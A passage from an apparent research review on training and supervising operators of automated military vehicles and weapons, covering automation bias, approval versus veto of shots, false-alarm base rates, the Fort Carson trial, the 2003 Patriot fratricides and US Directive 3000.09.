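*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic about training in general. It concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to favour the machine's answer over other evidence. The experiments partly support this. People who practise with an aid that never fails have no failures to notice, and 18 per cent of Bahner and colleagues' trained group still missed the first silent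 failure. But their method is worth using, because it cut such errors from 80 per cent to 18.

### Failures that training did not cover

The same experiments suggest that the benefit of experiencing one kind of failure transfers poorly to another. Trainees who had experienced missed faults checked more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. But both groups looked at only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74 per cent of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

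Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look around more when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues consider this a good sign, because it means people can distrust one function without distrusting the whole machine. It also means a course has to include failures of every important function.

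A larger experiment tested this with forty-five people, who trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept wrong diagnoses, and wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did. Perhaps people are less likely to look for the cause themselves when the system has given them a plausible explanation.

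For a ground vehicle, this would mean that drills with poor aim don't prepare operators for poor navigation. But nobody can stage every failure, so researchers have also tried teaching general rules. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested this in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008) with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. All had about four hours of training on a life-support simulation, including practice with five faults. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 learned six general rules, such as being careful not to confuse one fault with another and acting even if the situation is unfamiliar. The other 20 heard how the European space programme selects astronauts.

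A week later, both groups faced practised faults, new faults of a similar kind, and complex faults in which the obvious remedy was unavailable.

| Measure | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
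| Fatigue (0 to 100) | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The rules improved diagnosis, including of faults the trainees had never seen. They were also associated with worse control of the system during the fault and with more fatigue. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, because the diagnosis rules encouraged reflection while the control rules encouraged action. A supervisor of moving vehicles would face the same conflict, because a vehicle may travel some distance while she diagnoses the fault.

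Teaching people how the system works may transfer better. Sauer and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Hockey, Sauer and Wastell in which such teaching helped operators with new faults on several measures. It demands more of trainees than a list of rules, so it may suit experienced operators better than beginners. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020), a paper from a US Navy training centre, Anania, Atkinson and colleagues recommend combining instruction on how a system works with practice using it. They drew on earlier research and did not run a trial themselves.

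### How long the effect lasts

Military operators may go months between training and a serious failure, but these experiments cover a week at most. Manzey and colleagues followed the effects of one failure for two hours. In the 45-person experiment, training gave the groups different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

After a week, Sauer and colleagues' trainees misdiagnosed 40 per cent of the faults they had practised, even with a fault-finding guide in front of them. Sauer and colleagues didn't test them at the end of the training, so it is unclear how much they had forgotten and how much they had never learned. The rules were on a card beside each screen, on three posters and in a large projection on the wall, so their benefit doesn't show that anyone remembered them.

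Retention is difficult to measure because operators can learn from the test itself. The warned group in Bahner and colleagues' experiment seems to have learned from its first missed fault. If researchers tested the same operators after one, three and six months, the first test could refresh their skills for the second. Researchers would therefore need a separate trained group for each delay, and untrained groups tested at the same times. The results would show how often refresher training is necessary.

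### Learning to intervene too much

Training that makes operators more suspicious will help them catch failures, but it may also make them interfere with a vehicle that is working well. Bahner and colleagues counted the faults people missed and the wrong diagnoses they accepted, but not unnecessary interventions, so their results don't cover this possible harm.

Signal detection scores can separate better judgement from greater readiness to act. Suppose an operator faces ten occasions on which she should take over and ten on which she shouldn't, before and after a course:

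| | Needed overrides made | Unneeded overrides made | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| After the course | 8 | 5 | 0.75 | −0.37 |

After the course, the operator is no better at telling when the vehicle needs help. She is only more willing to take over, and telling her to intervene more often could have had the same effect without a course. An instructor who counted only the failures the operator caught would see an improvement from five to eight.

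Extra checking also takes time. In Bahner and colleagues' test, the group that had experienced failures opened 4.6 more readings a minute. If each reading took two seconds and they kept up that rate, they would have spent about 15 more minutes checking over the 100-minute test. On average, each person would have caught 0.66 more of the two missed faults. The extra checking would then save time only if an unnoticed fault lost more than about 23 minutes. On a spacecraft, the loss could be far greater. For a ground vehicle that loses 50 seconds, the checking would take more time than the failures.

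The number of failures in a training course can also mislead trainees. If the automation fails in two of ten exercises, they may expect it to fail as often in service. If a two-second check always reveals a failure that would otherwise cause a 50-second delay, the check is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 4 per cent. An operator who expects failures 20 per cent of the time would check every time, even if the true rate was 1 per cent and she should hardly ever check. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees how often the vehicle fails in service, and by including exercises in which it hesitates and then recovers.

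By contrast, Anania and colleagues quote a 2012 recommendation by the US Defense Science Board for training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". This makes sense for operators who reject a good vehicle, but giving the training to everyone would also increase trust in bad vehicles. Anania and colleagues' own goal of calibrated trust is better.

### Feedback after a mission

Freedy and colleagues planned to use their override scores in after-action reviews, in which a team goes over a mission with an instructor. The instructor could use the mission log to give more specific feedback on each decision.

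Suppose the log contains three decisions, and the instructor has estimates of the time each option would lose on average:

| Situation | Best action | What the trainee did | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated misses at a distant enemy | Drive closer (15 s) | Left the vehicle alone (37.5 s) | 22.5 s |
| One miss at a near enemy | Leave the vehicle alone (2.5 s) | Drove closer (15 s) | 12.5 s |
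| No target selected | Select one by hand (5 s) | Drove closer, then selected one (20 s) | 15 s |

The trainee intervened twice, which matched the number of interventions needed, but she lost 50 seconds that she could have saved. She missed a necessary intervention, made an unnecessary one, and mistook a targeting failure for a firing failure. Each of these errors calls for different practice.

Feedback on results alone may not teach people how far to rely on automation. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately how well they had performed with an automated aid whose reliability changed. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow the later changes, even though their performance did. This may be because a combined score doesn't show how much the person and the aid each contributed. A review could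 separate their contributions by comparing the trainee's decisions with what the vehicle would have done alone.

Bahner and colleagues' training included a simple form of such feedback. Participants wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how they had done, so they knew when they had missed one. The benefit therefore came from the failures and the feedback together, and a course that staged failures without discussing them might achieve less.

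### Training on a similar vehicle

Freedy and colleagues advise training operators on a vehicle like the one they will use. Their own results support this only weakly, but the process-control experiments support it better in one respect. If people learn to catch the particular failures they have experienced, the training vehicle should fail in the same ways as the real one, with the same symptoms and remedies.

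The training vehicle should probably fail more often than the real one. If the real vehicle has a serious failure in one mission in 50, about three in four trainees would complete 15 training missions on an exact copy without seeing one. They would be like Bahner and colleagues' warned group, most of whom missed the first failure. A better course might begin with frequent failures and end with failures as rare as in service, so that trainees also practise not intervening when the vehicle is working well.

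A direct test would need four groups. Two would train on a vehicle with poor aim and two on a vehicle with good aim, and one group from each pair would then switch to the other vehicle. If Freedy and colleagues are right, the groups that keep the same vehicle should lose less time to bad decisions about when to intervene. The trainers would have to tell everyone whether the vehicle had changed, because otherwise the test would instead measure how quickly people notice a change.

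Similarity is also hard to maintain when the vehicle's software changes. Anania and colleagues expect operators to need continuing training as automated capabilities grow. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which uses Tesla's driver assistance as a case study, lists the user's knowledge, experience and familiarity with a technology among the influences on automation bias. Familiarity with an old version can mislead operators. After an update that changes the vehicle's aim, they need to see a few staged failures of the new version more than they need to repeat the original course.

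## Automation in finding, selecting and firing on targets

The MITPAS vehicle selected its own targets and fired without needing the operator's approval, and the operator's main worry was losing time. With a real weapon, firing at the wrong target is a worse error than losing time. How often this error happens depends on how competent the automation is, which parts of the job it does, and how long the operator has to check them.

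### Five steps from detection to firing

An engagement has five steps. The operator or the machine detects an object, identifies whether it is hostile, selects it as the next target, approves the shot, and fires. An error in an early step affects all the later ones.

An operator who only approves shots depends on the machine for every earlier step. If the machine fails to detect an enemy, the operator gets no request for approval, and carefully checking the other requests won't reveal the miss. If it marks a friendly tank as hostile, the operator gets a request with a plausible but wrong answer, much like the wrong diagnoses that trainees accepted in the process-control experiments.

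### Recommending, waiting for a veto and acting alone

The operator may have to approve each shot, may have only a limited time to veto it, or may have no say. Requiring approval and allowing a veto give the same results when she has time to check every target. When she runs out of time and doesn't respond, a system that requires her approval holds fire, while one that only allows a veto shoots.

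Suppose the machine proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are hostile and 5 are friendly. The operator has time to check 80 and always recognises a friendly vehicle. Of the 20 she can't check, 19 are hostile and one is friendly.

| What the machine does | Hostile targets fired on | Friendly vehicles fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | 76 | 0 |
| Fires unless vetoed | 95 | 1 |
| Fires alone | 95 | 5 |

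If operators can veto attacks instead of having to approve each one, the team hits 19 more hostile targets but loses one more friendly vehicle. That is worthwhile only if losing the friendly vehicle is less than 19 times as bad as letting a hostile target go. It may be worthwhile against missiles heading towards a crowded base, but it probably isn't against suspected gunmen in a village, because they may still be there a minute later and killing a civilian can't be undone.

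The length of the veto period also limits how many targets an operator can check. If each check takes 10 seconds and the machine waits 30 seconds before firing, she can check three targets that appear together. If five appear, the machine fires on the last two before she can check them. Extending the period to 50 seconds would let her check all five but would give the enemy another 20 seconds. A veto that works well when few targets appear may therefore fail during a mass attack, when commanders most want the automation.

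### Why most alerts can be wrong

Real targets are usually rare among the objects a sensor picks up. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. If it detects 90 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other objects, it will give 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (0.05 × 990 = 49.5), so about 15 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

The same aid classifies 95 per cent of all the objects correctly, but an aid that never gave an alert would classify 99 per cent correctly. An operator can therefore learn little from overall accuracy about whether to fire when an alert appears.

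Better detection would hardly increase the share of the aid's alerts that are right. If the aid found all ten targets, that share would be about 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent instead would raise it to 48 per cent.

The aid can still be very useful to someone who checks its alerts. At 10 seconds per object, checking all 1,000 would take almost three hours, while checking only the 59 alerts takes about 10 minutes and misses one target. But if the aid could fire by itself, it would hit about 50 wrong objects.

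Human approval reduces this number, but perhaps not enough. If the operator approves 95 per cent of the true alerts and wrongly approves 5 per cent of the false ones, she will approve about 8.6 correct shots and 2.5 wrong ones, so more than one shot in five will still be wrong. This also assumes that her errors are independent of the aid's, but an object that looks enough like a tank for the software to misclassify it may well fool her too.

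### Aids that raise false alarms and aids that miss targets

A designer can reduce misses by making an aid alert more readily, but this produces more false alarms. Chen and Terrence (2008) compared the two kinds of error for the US Army Research Laboratory in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*. The Army was planning a combat vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner, but nobody whose main job was to control the platoon's unmanned ground vehicle. An earlier workload analysis had suggested giving this job to the gunner.

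Twenty-four students each completed three 15-minute scenarios. As gunners, they looked for ten hostile targets and ten civilians along a route. They also either watched video from a robot, examined still images from the robot or drove it with a joystick. Every 33 seconds they had to answer a question from a simulated crew member. An aid pointed towards hostile targets with a dot on the screen and vibrating pads around the waist.

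The aid was prone to false alarms for half of the participants and to misses for the other half. The last two columns average the results over the three robot tasks.

| Aid | Hostile targets it pointed to | False alerts | Hostile targets gunners detected | Civilians gunners reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 10 of 10 | 8 | 66% | 36% |
| Prone to misses | 2 of 10 | 0 | 55% | 49% |

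Chen and Terrence describe both aids as 60 per cent reliable because each was right on 12 of 20 occasions, but the aids were not equally useful. A gunner who followed every alert from the first aid could find all ten targets while making eight unnecessary checks, whereas following every alert from the second would find two targets.

Gunners did not use either aid in this way. They missed about a third of the targets that the first aid pointed to. With the second, they found between five and six targets on average, so they must have found most of them without its help.

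Which aid was worse depended on how well participants said they could concentrate and switch between tasks, in a questionnaire they filled in beforehand. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the miss-prone aid, and those who gave themselves low ratings did better with the one prone to false alarms. Chen and Terrence think the first group tended to ignore alerts from an aid that often raised false ones (low compliance), but kept searching when an aid was silent (low reliance). They think the second group followed alerts (high compliance), but also took silence to mean that there was nothing to find (high reliance). The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

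This explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few people. The analysis has 16 error degrees of freedom, which implies that the 24 participants were split into eight groups averaging three people each. One of the three supporting results also seems to have the wrong p-value. The result for civilians is reported as below 0.05, but the printed F(1,16) = 3.60 gives a p-value of about 0.08. The results for hostile targets and for the robot tasks are below 0.05.

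The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether either aid helped. The aids were only 60 per cent reliable, and Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon which found that aids below about 70 per cent reliability were worse than none.

Studies of target detection should pay more attention than they usually do to whether gunners notice civilians. Neither aid pointed to civilians, so gunners noticed them only by looking around. In their previous experiment, Chen and Terrence found that gunners with a reliable aid noticed fewer civilians than gunners without one. An aid could therefore improve a gunner's score against hostile targets while making civilians more likely to be hurt.

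Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, used an eye tracker to see where operators looked for targets. Thirty students searched for red dots in the camera views of simulated aircraft, with an aid that detected either 90 or 50 per cent of the dots. When they monitored four aircraft, students with the poorer aid trusted it less and spent longer looking at the camera views. Those with the better aid performed better. Frustration was the only part of workload that differed.

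It is sensible to look at the raw video more when an aid often misses targets. But the researchers had told one group that its aircraft had new sensors and the other that its sensors were old or worn out, so the students may have been acting on this description instead of learning from the misses. The published results are also interim and don't include averages, so the size of the differences is unknown.

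### Approval and veto compared

Lin (2017) directly compared approval with veto in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*. In a one-hour simulation, 101 students each managed four aircraft and did two kinds of task. One was to count the diamonds among other symbols on an image. The other was to look at a blurred picture of tanks, some of which the automation had marked as hostile, and decide whether to authorise a strike. Hostile and allied tanks differed slightly in body width and barrel length. An automated aid recommended answers in both tasks and was right 80 per cent of the time.

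For some participants, the recommendation took effect only if they accepted it. For the others, it took effect unless they chose a different answer within 30 seconds for the symbols or 20 seconds for the strikes.

| Result | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the aid | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Decisions never opened, per task | 5.1 | 7.1 |

Both differences were significant. People left more decisions to the machine under the veto arrangement, but their perceived workload did not differ.

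Part of the difference in reliance may come from the scoring. Under approval, a decision that ran out of time counted as one on which the participant had not followed the aid, and the veto arrangement had no such category. The difference was less than three percentage points, so the scoring could matter.

The unopened decisions are more worrying. With an aid that is wrong one time in five, 7.1 unopened decisions under a veto would lead to about 1.4 wrong actions that nobody had looked at. Under approval, 5.1 unopened decisions would cause none, but about four correct recommendations would go unused. The example of the 100 targets showed the same two problems.

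Workload had a larger effect than the choice between approval and veto. Some participants had about 6 tasks a minute and others about 14, and the busier group left an average of 12 strike decisions unopened. Across all participants, accuracy on strikes was 75.7 per cent, so they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation in time. Their accuracy on the symbols was 82.3 per cent, slightly better than the aid's.

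The accuracy score counts striking allied tanks and failing to strike hostile ones as equal errors, so it doesn't show that operators should accept every recommendation to strike. An operator who refused whenever she was unsure might score lower and still make better decisions. Researchers would have to report the two kinds of error separately to judge whether she did.

### Watching for two hours

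Real surveillance is often slow, and long periods of watching can reduce vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to rare or subtle events. In a later experiment with the same simulator, 131 students worked for two hours with only about two tasks a minute. They all had to approve the aid's recommendations, which were right either 60 or 87 per cent of the time.

With the less reliable aid, accuracy on strike decisions stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable aid. In laboratory tests of vigilance, most of the decline usually comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, so switching between several tasks may have delayed it here. Participants could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and the late recovery suggests that they could still do the task but had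 been trying less hard.

The timing is approximate. Each 15-minute period contained seven to nine strike decisions, so a few difficult pictures could have contributed to a dip.

On the strike task, participants accepted fewer of the aid's recommendations as time went on, even with the better aid. The researchers had expected tired people to accept more of them to save effort. Participants at first followed the aid more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end they followed it too little. Perhaps they had begun to avoid the work of evaluating its recommendations. Fatigue does not always make people rely too much on automation, and a supervisor can't assume that an operator near the end of a shift is approving everything.

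### Switching the aid on when the operator needs it

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested an adaptive aid with 16 young adults in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each participant had to identify targets from an aircraft, deal with a ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answer radio calls, and press a key when a unit on the map changed position.

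In a preliminary experiment, 16 participants noticed only 35 per cent of these changes when they were identifying targets, and only 13 per cent when the changes coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle. An operator may therefore approve a shot based on a map without noticing that the map has changed.

Each mission in the main experiment lasted five minutes. In the first condition, participants identified all the targets themselves. In the second, an automatic target recogniser took over this task halfway through every mission. In the third, it took over at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes by then. The first two columns show results for the second half of the mission.

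| Arrangement | Map changes noticed | Questions about the situation answered correctly | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Aid in every mission | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Aid only when needed | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped. Participants still had to monitor its results, but they no longer had to identify each target, and they used the time saved to follow the rest of the mission.

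Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that giving the aid only when needed was better than giving it every time. They report the improvement in noticing changes as 54 per cent in one part of the paper and 34 per cent in another. The second figure is about right, since 57.8 is 35 per cent more than 42.9.

But adaptation can hardly have caused this improvement. The 16 participants each flew four missions under the adaptive arrangement, and they fell below the threshold in 60 of those 64 missions, which turned the aid on. In those 60 missions, the aid came on at the same point and did the same job as in the fixed arrangement. The results were also the same when the researchers left out the participants who had not received the aid. Chance, or a belief that the system was responding to them, may explain why people did better. A fairer test would use a threshold that about half of the participants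 met, so that the two arrangements differed more often.

Parasuraman and colleagues don't state how reliable the recogniser was or describe any errors it made. The experiment therefore shows how much an aid can help when it works, but not what happens when it marks the wrong vehicle as an enemy.

### Routine work and failures

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. As automation did more of the work, performance in routine operation improved, but people's situation awareness and their performance when the automation failed tended to get worse. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In an engagement, automation crosses that boundary when it moves from identifying an object to selecting it as a target.

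Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose a more automated system saves 5 seconds on each target it handles properly but loses 200 seconds each time it fails. It saves time overall only if it fails on fewer than one target in 41. If a failure could kill someone on the operator's own side, the comparison also has to include that risk.

This result supports automating the search for targets before automating the choice of what to fire on. Automated identification can still cause harm, because a wrong label can mislead the person who makes the choice. The experiments in the meta-analysis covered many kinds of work besides targeting, and Lin's study gives only partial support. People with a veto left more decisions unopened, as the meta-analysis would suggest, but Lin does not report separately how well they performed when the aid was wrong.

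### Live fire at Fort Carson

The trial at Fort Carson in 2020 put soldiers in charge of armed robotic vehicles on a live-fire range. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners in four robotic-vehicle crews, and four others operated the two crewed vehicles from which the soldiers commanded them. Trained evaluators scored each crew on seven engagements, with 70 to 100 points needed to qualify in each. The table summarises the scores that Brewer and colleagues report:

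| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Scores below 70 | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | none | 689 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | one 0 | 600 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | none | 685 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | three 0s and a 5 | 299 |

The published total for crew 3 is 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, and the published average for the four crews fits the higher figure. The crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of the 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures. Its members were slow to identify targets and then to fire on them.

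These scores provide little information about the automation. Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, partly because the vehicles had technical problems and could drive themselves only at limited speed. The trial also did not compare these crews with crews of ordinary armoured vehicles.

The crews performed well without trusting the vehicles much. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robotic vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.5. Because the system was immature, this low trust may have been well calibrated, and doing the work by hand may have been appropriate. Raising those ratings through training before fixing the vehicles could have made the crews less safe.

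Gunners also gave the vehicles' self-driving a low rating, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners picked up this opinion from the operators. If so, the ratings from one crew are not independent, which makes a small sample even less informative. Distrust can apparently spread from one person to another, as well as from one machine to another, so someone who has never seen a function fail may still refuse to use it.

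### The Patriot losses

Crews at Fort Carson used less automation than was available to them, whereas crews of the Patriot air-defence system relied on automation too much during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both of its crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to the British board of inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

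One member of the crew could approve or stop the shot, but had little independent information to judge it by. Some of the crew's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their contact with other units. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on identifying false alarms. If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. It is fair to call this misplaced reliance, but much of the fault lay with those who had left the crew without a better basis for the decision.

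The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, came to a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. That made sense for defence against heavy missile attacks, in which people might be too slow. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement.

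With such a ratio, even a very low error rate causes losses. If the system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets over the campaign, alongside nine real ones. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible. Without those changes, a later approval step would have done little good, since the operators' screen would still have shown a missile.

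### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that fire unless an operator overrides them. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify targets itself, but it engages only those that an operator has selected.

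The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

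These requirements address several of the faults in the Patriot case, but "appropriate" is open to interpretation because the directive sets no minimum time for checking a target and no maximum share of false alerts. An operator who must approve 59 alerts in a minute, 50 of them false, formally selects every target but has only about one second to check each. Testers could measure how much judgement the operator exercises by including friendly vehicles among the proposed targets and counting how many the operator prevents the weapon from firing on.
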